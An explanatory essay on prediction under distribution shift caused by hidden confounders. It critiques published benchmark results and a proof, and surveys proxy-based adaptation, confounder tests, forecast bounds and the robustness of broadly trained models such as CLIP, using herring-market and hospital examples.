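These figures are averages over five random choices of settings for each model, with no tuning, so differences of half a point mean little. The neural network's accuracy did rise with the full set in the old environments, from 81.93% to 83.64%, which is consistent with some of the additional inputs being useful only locally. Group DRO's accuracy fell by more than five points with the full set even in the old environments, which suggests a problem with training rather than a shift.

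A non-causal input can also create a concept shift, so whether another input helps depends on what else influences that input. For example, the supplier's newsletter runs long when there is a local festival or news about wholesale costs. Suppose festivals occur in 10% of weeks everywhere, independently of cost news. Where cost news also comes in 10% of weeks, 53% of long newsletters coincide with a festival. Where it comes in half of all weeks, only 18% do. A forecaster who learned what a long newsletter implies for sales where cost news is rare would be misled where it is frequent, even though festivals are equally common in both places and have the same effect on sales.

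Reddy and colleagues also tuned three of the methods on five datasets. The neural network scored 80.89% in the new environments, group DRO 79.64% and IRM 65.48%. About two-thirds of the gap between the neural network and group DRO came from the hospital readmissions dataset. Group DRO scored very slightly higher than the neural network on the unemployment dataset.

IRM's average is low partly because it failed to train. On the diabetes data, its accuracy averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 32 points across runs that differed only in their random starting values. On three other datasets, its accuracy was the same in every run, as it would be if it gave everyone the same answer. This failure makes IRM of little practical use, but it is weak evidence about whether the data contain invariant relations.

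### Concept-shift figures that cannot be right

Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure the shifts directly, using mutual information. They measured label shift with I(Y; E), the number of bits by which learning the environment E reduces uncertainty about the outcome Y. Their measure of concept shift was I(Y; E | X), the same reduction when the inputs X are already known. It is zero if the outcome at each input has the same distribution in every environment.

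Reddy and colleagues report a concept shift between 1.88 and 2.13 bits for seven of the eight datasets. These values are impossible, because a yes-or-no outcome has at most one bit of uncertainty, and learning the environment cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. They mention the one-bit limit for two-valued variables in an appendix. If they had used natural logarithms instead of bits, the limit would be lower, at 0.69.

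The figures also break the chain rule, an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y)

Each side is the total information that the inputs and the outcome together give about the environment. Reddy and colleagues report all four quantities, so anyone can calculate the concept shift from the other three. For hospital readmissions, it should be 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078 bits, but they report 2.032 bits.

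| Dataset | Label shift, reported | Concept shift, reported | Concept shift, from the chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.068 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.030 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.075 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health coverage | 0.412 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.019 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.048 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.183 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
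| Pupils' answers | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The error probably comes from the software that estimated these quantities, which relies on distances between data points and can be inaccurate when many variables take only a few values. Reddy and colleagues repeated each estimate on ten random subsets and found that it was significantly different from zero. This makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't rule out an error that the software makes every time.

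The figures in the last column are also unreliable, because they depend on three other estimates from the same software. If they were roughly right, concept shift would still matter. Suppose two environments are equally large, and people with the same inputs have a one-third chance of the outcome in the first and a two-thirds chance in the second. Knowing a person's environment then provides about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome, which is close to the figure for hospital readmissions.

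Even correct figures would not show that hidden confounding caused the shifts. Reddy and colleagues reason that a shift in a hidden confounder changes P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), and that all four changed. But all four can also change without such a shift, if a new eligibility rule changes P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) and a separate difference between the populations changes P(X). Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible hidden confounders. For food stamps, it suggested each state's economic policies, some of which are part of the mechanism that decides who gets food stamps. The list may suggest what to measure next, but it is not evidence that any of these confounders shifted.

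### A proof with a gap

The theoretical part of the paper has a separate problem. Let φ(X) be the features that a model extracts from the inputs and Ŷ its prediction. Reddy and colleagues claim in their Proposition 4.2 that if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The left side is how much the prediction reveals about the outcome. The first term on the right is how much the features reveal about it to someone who knows the environment, and the second is the information in the features that the prediction leaves out. The paper concludes from this that a model should learn a separate relation for each environment instead of looking for one that holds everywhere.

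The correct equation, which they derive on the way, has two more terms on the right, + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ(X)). The proposition is true only if these two are equal and cancel out. When X causes Y, the proof relies on two inequalities to show this:

I(φ(X); E | Y) ≥ I(φ(X); E)

I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ(X))

They support the second by arguing that knowing the features partly blocks the path from the environment to the outcome. But the hidden confounder also affects the outcome directly, and knowing the features does not block that path.

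Two coin tosses give a counterexample to the second inequality. Let U and N be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, and let the environment E equal U. Set X = U + N and Y = X − U. The hidden cause U affects both X and Y, and X affects Y, as the proposition requires. But Y always equals N, which is independent of E, so I(Y; E) = 0.

Suppose someone knows X. If X is 0 or 2, she already knows both coins. If X is 1, which happens half of the time, one coin is 1 and the other is 0, and she can work out which is which from the environment. She therefore learns one bit from the environment half of the time, so I(Y; E | X) = 0.5. The inequality fails here because it would require 0 to be at least 0.5.

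The proposition then gives the wrong answer too. The best prediction from X is the probability that Y = 1, which is 0, ½ or 1 depending on X. This prediction leaves out nothing relevant, so the last term in the proposition is zero. Someone who knows the environment can work out Y from X, so the proposition implies that the prediction carries one bit, when it carries only half a bit. The proposition would still fail if U didn't quite cancel out, because slightly changing the probabilities would change these quantities only slightly.

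The chain rule implies that I(φ(X); E | Y) − I(φ(X); E) always equals I(Y; E | φ(X)) − I(Y; E). The first inequality in the proof requires this difference to be zero or more, and the second requires it to be zero or less. Both can be true only if it is exactly zero, which is what the proof was supposed to establish. The difference could still be small in practice. In the chain-rule figures above, concept shift is close to label shift in most of the datasets, but it is larger in seven of the eight, whereas the second inequality requires it to be no larger.

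Later work repeats the claim. Reddy, under the name Gowtham Reddy Abbavaram, presented the paper with the same colleagues at a machine learning conference in 2026. Their slides (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, *When Shifts Happen*) restate the proposition as a theorem with the same inequalities and repeat the accuracy figures, but leave out the table of concept shifts. Rubio-Madrigal, Burkholz and colleagues start from the same equation in their slides for the 2026 work on boosted trees.

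None of this affects the accuracy figures, and hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation for them, since a change in the mix of a hidden confounder can change P(Y | X). But there are other explanations, and the proof does not show which is correct. The advice to learn a separate relation for each environment is also hard to follow in a new place, where nobody has seen any outcomes. In a simulation, Reddy and colleagues improved a linear model by giving it summaries of the inputs in each environment, such as their average and spread. This is similar to using the spread of doses to predict the slope in the invented hospitals, and it has the same weakness, because two places with the same inputs can have different hidden causes.

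### The case for causal models

Defenders of causal models can reply that these benchmarks do not test what the theory promises. The theoretical guarantee, as Nastl and Hardt set it out, concerns the worst case:

average error of the causal model in the new environment ≤ min_f max_Q (average error of model f in environment Q)

Here Q ranges over every environment that someone could create by setting the inputs to any values, however extreme, without changing the mechanism that produces the outcome. The right side is the lowest worst-case error that any model can achieve. A model with this guarantee can still predict worse than other models in every environment likely to occur.

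Suppose a clinic wants to predict how ill people will become after exposure to a chemical. Let X be the exposure and Y = X + e the severity of the illness. A blood test gives S = Y + v, and X, e and v are independent with variances of 1. A model that uses only the exposure has a mean squared error of 1. The best model that uses both the exposure and the blood test predicts (X + S)/2 and has an error of 0.5.

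If a new clinic's machine reads c units too high, the model that uses the blood test has an error of 0.5 + c²/4, while the causal model's error stays at 1. The causal model is therefore better only if c is greater than about 1.4. The other model's error is 25.5 at c = 10 and has no upper limit as c grows, so the causal model is much better in the worst case.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tasks in Nastl and Hardt resemble the slightly faulty machine. In three tasks where the full set of inputs had predicted much better than the causal set, they found that many of the non-causal inputs had almost the same relation to the outcome in the old and new environments. Discarding such inputs makes a model's predictions worse. For example, if symptoms have the same relation to an illness everywhere a model will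 be used, there is no reason to ignore them just because they are effects.

They also ran a simulation to show when the result reverses. In a simplified version with one causal input X and one other input R, both with a variance of 1 and independent of each other, the outcome is

Y = X + sR + noise with variance 1

Both models are trained with s = 1. In a new environment, the full model, which uses both X and R, has an error of 1 + (1 − s)², and the causal model, which uses only X, has an error of 1 + s². If s is still 1, the full model has the lower error, 1 against 2. If s becomes −1, the causal model does, 2 against 5. The errors are equal at s = 0.5, so including R increases the error only if R loses more than half of its influence. Strictly, R is a cause of Y in this equation, and the mechanism is what changes, but the arithmetic is the same if R is only a clue to a hidden cause and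 the clue loses its value.

Machlanski and colleagues also object that the "causal" inputs were often the unstable ones. In the income task, place of birth and race had some of the largest concept shifts of any input. In a task about public health coverage, so did age, poor eyesight and difficulty remembering. They conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified these inputs or hidden confounders were present.

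A third possibility is that some causes are unobserved, as is usually the case. A causal mechanism is stable only given all of the causes. The relation between income and place of birth, for example, averages over everything else that affects income, such as occupation, so it can differ between regions even if place of birth is a true cause and nothing confounds it. Causes may also be measured with so much error that a model learns little from them, while a consequence of the outcome gives a clear signal.

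Nastl and Hardt would accept much of this, since they say that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. The remaining dispute is about who has to produce evidence, and they want supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets on which those methods predict better. One candidate they mention is the pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk, if it were used outside the hospital that had sent those patients to intensive care. They also cite promising results on two image collections, one of wild animals.

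According to work by Salaudeen and others, cited by Machlanski and colleagues, a benchmark can tell the two approaches apart only if a misleading clue changes enough between training and testing, ideally by reversing. This is a sensible requirement for testing the theory, but datasets chosen to meet it cannot show how often such changes happen. Ordinary benchmarks are better evidence of what a typical user will face, if their environments resemble the places where people will use the models.

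The choice therefore depends partly on how much harm a rare, large error would do. A company that predicts incomes in a neighbouring region would do better with all the inputs. A clinic whose blood-testing machine could harm patients if it were badly wrong might accept a higher error on ordinary days to limit the error on the worst day.

Even in the clinic, this guarantee holds only if the mechanism and the mix of unmeasured causes stay the same. In the invented hospitals, the unrecorded severity of illness changed along with the doses, so the guarantee did not apply. A model that used the drug's true effect had a higher error in the third hospital than any other method.

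## What can be done when the shifting cause is not measured?

The mix of households in Blank's town has changed, and the official has no record of which households buy the herrings. His options depend on what else he knows. If the sales records contain a clue to who the buyers are, he may be able to calculate the new elasticity before anyone changes a price. If he has records from several towns but no such clue, he can test for a hidden confounder and sometimes recover a causal effect. If he knows nothing about the new mix, he can only widen the range of his forecast or collect new data.

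### A marker on the purchases

Suppose the Friday households make 90% of their herring purchases on a Friday, and the sausage-eaters make 20% of theirs then. The day of the sale is a proxy for the type of buyer. If all purchases are the same size and Friday households make a share s of them, the share of sales that fall on a Friday is

m = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s), so s = (m − 0.2) / 0.7

If 76% of sales now fall on a Friday, the Friday households' share is (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.8. Their elasticity is 0.5 and the sausage-eaters' is 2.0, so the market elasticity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.8.

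To do this, the official must already know each type's elasticity and how often each type buys on a Friday. He might have these four numbers from an old survey that asked buyers about their religion. He also has to assume that none of them has changed and that no third type of household has moved in.

The official can make a serious error if the marker changes. Suppose the market starts staying open late on Fridays, and sausage-eaters now make 60% of their purchases then. If 76% of sales fall on a Friday, the Friday households' share is actually (0.76 − 0.6) / 0.3, or about 0.53, and the elasticity is 1.2. He would still calculate an elasticity of 0.8 and advise against a price cut that would have raised revenue. He would have a clear warning only if the Friday share of sales fell below 20% or rose above 90%, because no mix of the two types could produce that share at the old rates.

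The marker also has to separate the types well. With a sample of 1,000 sales, the official's elasticity estimate would typically be wrong by about 0.03. If the two types made 55% and 45% of their purchases on Fridays, the typical error would be about 0.24, because he would divide by the difference between those shares, 0.1, instead of 0.7.

### Learning the groups from old data

Often nobody has done such a survey. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, show how to estimate a marker's rates even if nobody has ever observed the groups. They consider a model trained at one hospital and used at another, where the hidden groups might be levels of income. The old hospital has each patient's test results, diagnosis and region, which is a proxy for income. It also has a doctor's summary of each case, such as whether an infection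 has spread, which they call a "concept". The new hospital supplies only test results. The method has four steps:

1. Take the old patients with the same summary. Count how often each region occurs with each test result, first among all these patients and then among those with the disease. Both tables mix the same groups, but the table for the disease gives more weight to groups in which it is common. Comparing the tables reveals what share of each group lives in each region.
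2. Use those shares to estimate how likely a patient with given test results is to belong to each group, and how likely the disease is in each group at those results.
3. Compare how common each test result is at the two hospitals. If results typical of one group have become more common, that group has probably grown. Solving a set of linear equations gives the ratio of each group's new share to its old one.
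4. Recalculate the probability of disease with the new shares.

In the third step, the test results do the job that the day of sale did in the herring market. The formula for the last step is

P_new(y | x) ∝ Σ_u P_old(y | x, u) × P_old(u | x) × P_new(u) / P_old(u)

Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients at the old hospital and 90% at the new one. At the old hospital, 20% of patients with a certain test result belonged to this group. Of these, 80% had the disease, compared with 10% of the others with that result, so the overall risk for that result was 24%. At the new hospital, the group is 9 times as common and everyone else is one-ninth as common, so the weights become 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and 0.8 / 9 ≈ 0.09. The group now accounts for about 95% of patients with this result, and the overall risk is about 77%.

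The method needs strong assumptions. The mix of groups may change, but everything within a group must stay the same. A patient's region must be related to the other variables only through the group. Within a group, the doctor's summary must contain all the information in the test results about the disease. There must be at least as many regions, and as many distinct test results, as groups. Every group at the new hospital must also have occurred at the old one (overlap). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues admit that analysts typically cannot test such assumptions, because the groups are hidden.

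The task is much easier if the groups are recorded in the old data, even if they can't be recorded in new data. For example, a hospital might have collected sensitive demographic details for a study but not have them when doctors use the model. The analyst can then estimate everything in the first two steps directly, without a proxy or a concept.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which one group grew from 10% to 90%. They measured performance in the new environment with the ranking score that Zech and colleagues used for X-rays. A model trained only on the old data scored 0.69, a neural network version of the method scored 0.81, and a model trained on outcomes from the new environment scored 0.92. Reweighting the old cases to match the new inputs scored 0.33, which is worse than guessing. A version of the method that followed the four steps more literally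 did worse than the unadapted model when the proxy was this noisy.

### Predicting without estimating the groups

The official can sometimes skip the hidden groups entirely. Earlier he had data from two towns with elasticities of 1.7 and 1.1, where Friday households bought 20% and 60% of the herrings. Suppose he doesn't know those shares, or even that there are two types of household, but he does know that 34% of sales in one town and 62% in the other fall on a Friday. The line through these two points is

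elasticity = 1.7 − 2.14 × (m − 0.34)

For a town where 76% of sales fall on a Friday, this gives 0.8, the same answer as before.

A function that turns a proxy into a prediction in this way is called a "bridge function". In *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) prove that a bridge fitted in several old environments also works in a new one if the proxy has the same relation to the hidden cause everywhere. This requires at least as many old environments, and at least as many proxy values, as hidden groups, and the environments must differ enough. With three types of household, two towns would be too few. If the hidden cause varies continuously, as the severity of an illness does, no finite number of environments guarantees the right answer. The error should still shrink as analysts add environments, if the relations are smooth.

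This approach requires the proxy in the new environment as well as the old ones. A second version needs only one old environment, but it also needs concepts in both the old and new environments.

Tsai and colleagues tried both versions on real chest X-rays. They created a shift by resampling patients to change how having no abnormality depended on sex. Age was the proxy, and the radiologist's report was the concept. The version with concepts regained much of the performance of a model trained in the new environment. The version with several environments barely beat ordinary training on the pooled data and did no better than similar methods that used only the old data.

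They suggest that their two old environments may have been too few or too similar, given the noise in the data. In the herring example, if the official's elasticity for each town is typically wrong by 0.05, his prediction for the third town is typically wrong by 0.08. If the two towns had been more similar, with 34% and 41% of their sales on Fridays, the typical error would be about 0.39, because he would have to extend a line through two close points a long way.

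Some proxies cannot distinguish all the hidden causes. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, give the example of an expert who rates drones from several manufacturers and gives some the same rating even though their quality differs. They group hidden causes that produce the same distribution of the proxy into one class. According to their theorem, a single correct predictor still exists for the new environment, and analysts can recover it if the old environments contain these classes in sufficiently different proportions.

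The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose there are two kinds of sausage-eater, with elasticities of 1 and 3, and both make 20% of their purchases on Fridays. In each of the two old towns, the two kinds buy equal amounts, so their average elasticity is 2 and the official finds the same line as before. In the new town, the only sausage-eaters are those with an elasticity of 1. The line still predicts an elasticity of 0.8, but the true elasticity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The theorem's conditions are still satisfied, because they restrict how outcomes relate to the classes only in the old environments. The prediction would be right if the two kinds of sausage-eater had the same elasticity or always bought in the same proportions. Rahiminasab and colleagues warn that a proxy may miss the part of a shift that affects the outcome.

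### A separate predictor for each hidden group

*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixture of experts, a model that combines several predictors called experts. The method uses a proxy to estimate how likely each case is to belong to each hidden group, then trains one expert per group. In a new environment, it estimates the new mix from the inputs and gives more weight to the experts for groups that have grown. For the grocer, at a price of 80 cents, one expert might predict sales of 220 cans in Lent and the other 120 in ordinary weeks. In her new shop, where Lent makes up 60% of the 80-cent weeks, the combined prediction would be 180.

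Analysts need the proxy only for training, and they don't need a concept. They can also replace the proxy with data from several sources, only one of which has to include outcomes. For example, one health centre might record who develops a disease while others record only their patients' age, sex and diet.

As before, the proxy must distinguish the groups, and overlap must hold. There must also be some fairly clear cases of each group. If η is the probability of membership in the clearest case, for the group where this is lowest, the error in estimating who belongs to which group is at most proportional to

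(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This is 0.01 for η = 0.99 and 2 for η = 0.6. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 when there are many informative inputs. That is plausible, but the same inputs would make the problem less serious. If they reveal almost everyone's group, P(Y | X) hardly depends on the mix, and an ordinary model trained on enough data would already be fairly stable. The method should help most when the inputs make the group clear in some cases but not in many others.

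### Avoiding the inputs that the hidden cause affects

The method by Dharmakeerthi and colleagues needs no proxy. It relies on combinations of inputs that vary in the same way in the old and new environments. Their motivating example is a model of economic output in European regions, trained on rural regions and used in historically urban ones. The inputs include literacy, urbanisation and the quality of institutions. Urbanisation differs between the two sets of regions, but earlier research gives reason to expect the quality of institutions to be more stable.

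The method assumes that only the hidden confounder's distribution changes. If something else changes too, the inputs can look stable even though their relation to the outcome has changed. In the drug example, doses can vary equally at two hospitals even if the best slopes differ, because the variation can come from either the patients or the doctors. Comparing the hospitals would then give no reason to discard the dose.

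### Testing for a hidden confounder

With data from several environments, such as hospitals, an analyst can sometimes detect a hidden confounder without a proxy for it. In *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) propose checking whether one patient's treatment helps predict the outcome of another patient at the same hospital, after adjusting for the second patient's treatment and the recorded characteristics of both.

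Suppose again that average severity has a variance of 0.75 across hospitals and that severity has a variance of 0.25 within each hospital. If another patient at your hospital received a high dose, the hospital probably treats sicker people, so you are probably sicker than we would infer from your own dose alone. Your expected improvement falls by about 0.65 units for each additional unit of the other patient's dose. If doctors ignored severity when choosing doses, we could learn only how readily the hospital prescribes from the other patient's dose, and that would not help predict your improvement once your own dose is known.

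This reasoning assumes that prescribing habits and the other mechanisms vary independently between hospitals. If hospitals that prescribe generously also have better nurses, the test could indicate a confounder among patients where there is none. In simulations, some using real data on twins, the test was usually correct, particularly when the confounding was strong.

The test becomes less sensitive as the number of recorded characteristics grows, so Karlsson and Krijthe proposed a different one in 2025. The analyst fits a model of treatment and a model of outcomes in each environment, then checks whether the two models' coefficients vary together across environments. Unlike a simple comparison of estimated effects, this doesn't require the true effect to be the same everywhere. But a positive result shows only that at least one assumption is wrong, and that could be the assumed shape of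 the model rather than the assumption that there is no confounder. With five hospitals, a simple correlation between two coefficients would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.36 for 30 hospitals.

Reddy and Balasubramanian also propose a measure that compares P(Y | X) with P(Y | do(X)), and P(X | Y) with P(X | do(Y)). Without a confounder, at least one of these pairs must match, because X and Y cannot cause each other. The measure is based on the smaller of the two differences, so it is zero when there is no confounding. To calculate it, an analyst needs environments in which something has changed X and others in which something has changed Y.

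### Recovering an effect from two environments

Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, ask when two environments are enough to calculate a causal effect despite a hidden confounder. They assume that all relations are linear and that the effect is the same in both environments, so their results would not apply to the market elasticity in Blank's town.

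In the drug example, suppose the two hospitals differ only in how much their doctors' readiness to prescribe varies, with a variance of 1 in one and 4 in the other. All the averages are zero, and the effect of the drug is

β = (difference in the average of X × Y) / (difference in the average of X²)

The average of X × Y is 0.5 at one hospital and 3.5 at the other, and the averages of X² are 1.25 and 4.25, respectively. The formula gives (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.25 − 1.25) = 1, which is the true effect. The hidden severity contributes equally to both hospitals' averages, so it cancels when they are subtracted.

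Suppose the hospitals differ only in the variance of severity, which is 0.25 in one and 1 in the other. The same formula gives −1.5 / 0.75 = −2. Kivva and colleagues show how to recover the correct effect, 1, provided that the doctors' readiness does not follow a bell curve and the analyst knows that severity is what changed. If she knows only that either severity or readiness changed, both 1 and −2 remain possible, and she cannot tell whether the drug helps or harms. Under some mild conditions, she can find a unique answer if the change was instead in how strongly the hidden cause influences either the dose or the outcome.

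Kivva and colleagues prove that if the distributions of severity and readiness both differ between the two hospitals, no amount of data from them can identify the effect. This limitation is serious because real hospitals are likely to differ in both their patients and their doctors. Even a correct estimate of the effect would help the manager who is thinking of raising every dose, but not the insurer.

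### Forecasting a range

An analyst who doesn't know the new mix can calculate a range of predictions from a limit on how much the mix could have changed. Consider all the cases with some input, and let p be the old probability of an outcome among them. If the share of these cases with each hidden cause has grown or shrunk by at most a factor of Γ, the new probability lies between

max[p/Γ, 1 − Γ(1 − p)] and min[Γp, 1 − (1 − p)/Γ]

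For an old risk of 10% and Γ = 2, the new risk is between 5% and 20%. For an old risk of 50%, it is between 25% and 75%. The bounds hold for any number of hidden causes, and the analyst doesn't need to know what they are, but the mechanism must stay fixed. The bounds also don't apply if new causes appear, because the frequency of a cause that never occurred before has grown by more than any finite factor.

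The analyst has to choose Γ by judgement. After the factory closure in Blank's town, the sausage-eaters' share of purchases fell from 53% to 20%, a factor of about 2.7, so a limit of 2 would have been too small. Karlsson and Krijthe describe a related practice, sensitivity analysis, in which researchers calculate how large the bias would be if a hypothetical confounder had a given strength. Researchers can always do this analysis, unlike a test for confounding, but it provides no evidence that such a confounder exists.

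An unreliable proxy can also give a useful range. Suppose the official knows only that sausage-eaters make between 10% and 40% of their purchases on Fridays. If 76% of all sales fall on a Friday and the Friday households still make 90% of their purchases that day, the market elasticity is between 0.76 and 0.92. The whole range is below 1, so he can still advise fishmongers that a price cut would reduce revenue.

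Bounds that allow for the worst possible change are often too wide to be useful. Yujin Jeong and Dominik Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, instead assume that two populations differ through many small random changes. In a simplified version, the standard error of an average becomes

σ × √(1/n + δ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, n is the number of cases and δ measures the size of the random shifts. With σ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the standard error is 0.051 instead of the usual 0.01. Collecting ten times as much data from the old population would reduce it only to 0.050.

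Researchers can estimate δ from one data set by calculating the same quantity in several ways that should agree, such as adjusting for different sets of variables. If the results differ by more than sampling error would explain, the excess indicates how large the shifts are. Like the method for the replication projects, this one can fail if a single large event changes the mix.

### Starting again with fresh data

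Robbins advised economists in 1935 to estimate the elasticity again from recent data. This requires no proxy and no assumption about which cause has changed, but somebody has to notice the change and then wait for enough new outcomes.

Detecting a change from sales alone can take a long time. At 80 cents, the grocer's new shop sells an average of 180 cans a week, compared with 160 in her old ledger. Weekly sales at that price have a standard deviation of about 49 cans because they depend on whether it is Lent. She would need about 24 weeks at 80 cents for the difference of 20 cans to equal two standard errors. Since she charges that price in about 8 weeks out of 30, this would take some 90 weeks. Even then, she would have only about an even chance of noticing the change if she used two standard errors as her threshold. A lower threshold would alert her sooner but cause more false alarms.

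A large hospital could collect enough cases much faster, but some outcomes take years to appear. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within three years cannot fully check this year's predictions until three years from now. In the meantime, it could watch for changes in applicants' recorded characteristics, which are available immediately. But such changes may be harmless, and a hidden cause can change without affecting the recorded characteristics. For example, if a shop sets its prices by tossing a coin, the share of weeks at each price would stay the same even if weeks of Lent became twice as common.

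New data may also be expensive to collect. To estimate the elasticity again, the official would need to see how buyers respond to different prices, and fishmongers could lose money in the meantime. If he already knows how each type of buyer behaves and still trusts the Friday marker, he needs only a sample of sales at the current price.

A few outcomes from the new environment can still help a lot. Rahiminasab and colleagues compared methods on five datasets, with five sizes of shift in each. Some of the datasets contained real inputs, but the researchers generated the hidden causes, proxies and outcomes themselves and deliberately made the proxies imperfect. Ordinary training with a few of these new outcomes had a lower error than the method by Tsai and colleagues in 14 of the 25 comparisons. Rahiminasab and colleagues' own method used both a proxy and a few new outcomes, and chose which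 cases to collect proxies for. It had a lower error than ordinary training in 24 comparisons and a lower error than the method by Tsai and colleagues in 23.

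## Does training on very broad data remove the problem?

In an early American handwriting-recognition competition, the training examples came from Census workers and the official test examples from high-school students. Systems that misread less than 1% of the Census workers' writing did much worse on the students'. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) recounts how Yann LeCun later put writing from both groups into the training data and the test data. A change in the proportions of the two groups should matter less to a system trained on both.

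Developers of large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, do something similar on a huge scale. They train on web pages that people wrote in many places and years, so the training data covers many mixes of causes. The rest of a user's request, called the context, may also reveal which cause is at work. If a grocer mentions hot cross buns, the model can infer that it is probably Lent, even if few of its training pages mentioned Lent.

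### Guessing the cause from the context

Suppose a hidden cause was present in 1% of the training cases, which gives it prior odds of 1 to 99. A request contains five independent clues, each three times as likely if the cause is present. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by three for each clue:

(1/99) × 3⁵ = 243/99

The odds are now 243 to 99, a probability of about 0.71. The weight on this cause in the mixture formula has risen from 0.01 to 0.71 without any retraining.

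The training proportions matter less as clues accumulate. If the cause is present in half of the cases where people use the model, the correct odds after five clues are 243 to 1, a probability of 0.996, so the model's 0.71 is still much too low. After ten clues, the model's probability is 0.998 and the correct one is almost 1.

But no number of clues can reveal a cause that never occurred in training, because its prior odds are zero, and zero multiplied by 243 is still zero. A model might handle a new way of cooking herrings if it resembles an old one closely enough.

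Context is also useless if it is equally likely under each cause, because it leaves the odds unchanged. For example, the spread of doses in the invented hospitals did not show whether the patients or the doctors varied more. A model given thousands of such doses would still have to rely on how common each kind of hospital was in its training data.

Clues can mislead a model too. If all five come from one press release, they count as only one clue, and the correct odds are 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. A clue can also change its meaning, as the Friday marker did when the herring market began staying open late.

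Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models do something like this calculation. To predict the next words of a document, a model has to infer the hidden "concept" running through it. When a prompt contains several worked examples, the model can infer the concept they share and apply it to a new case. Xie and colleagues trained networks on a small collection of artificial texts and found that the networks learned from examples in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats a model's output as inference over concepts it learned in training. If this account is right, a prompt selects among concepts the model already has.

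### Context in place of an environment label

*Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a training method called in-context risk minimisation (ICRM). During training, the model receives a series of images from one environment and predicts the label of each from that image and the earlier ones, without their labels. In a new environment, it can use the earlier images as clues to what kind of environment it is in.

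They compared ICRM with ordinary training on four image collections. The average accuracy in new environments was:

| Task | Ordinary training | ICRM without context | ICRM with 100 earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters by new writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Digits rotated by new angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Photographs with new distortions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% |

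The handwriting result fits the hopeful argument well. Seeing someone's other characters, which reveal their style, raised accuracy by nine points. In the tumour task, however, the whole improvement came before the model had seen any other images from the new hospital, and seeing them slightly lowered its accuracy. ICRM did just as well on this task when Gupta and colleagues trained it on series that mixed images from different hospitals. The model must therefore have gained something other than the ability to recognise a hospital. They suggest that it learned better image features, although their own theory predicts that ICRM without context will behave like ordinary training.

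They also prove that context can lead to the best possible predictions in some new environments. The theorem, which covers a setting with two outcomes, requires the new environment to be closer to one of the training environments than to any training environment with its two outcomes swapped.

A model needs more examples to tell two environments apart when their averages are closer, as *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) found in a simulation. For instance, if two environments produce bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, it takes about nine observations on average to move the odds on the correct environment from 1 to 99 to even. At half that distance, it takes about 37.

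### Why CLIP was more robust

The best early evidence that broad data helps came from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million web images and their accompanying text. Most earlier image classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers collected new photographs by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet's, most of these classifiers lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP models lost about six.

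CLIP differed from its predecessors in several ways, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for the improvement. They measured what researchers call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy expected from an ImageNet model that does equally well on old images

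If ImageNet models that score 75% on old images usually score 63% on new ones, a model that scores 75% on the old images and 69% on the new ones has an effective robustness of six points. Without this adjustment for accuracy on the old images, a model could appear more robust just because it was more accurate on both sets.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues found the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. Models trained on the captions were no more robust than models trained on ordinary labels for the same photographs. They then took a more varied collection of captioned images and replaced the captions with simple labels. Models trained on these labels performed about as well as CLIP-style models trained on the same images with the captions. They concluded that CLIP was robust mainly because its training images were varied. Captions had helped indirectly,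 by making it easy to use images that nobody had labelled.

The amount of data was not the reason, since earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The grocer's million weeks of records have the same limitation because they all come from one shop.

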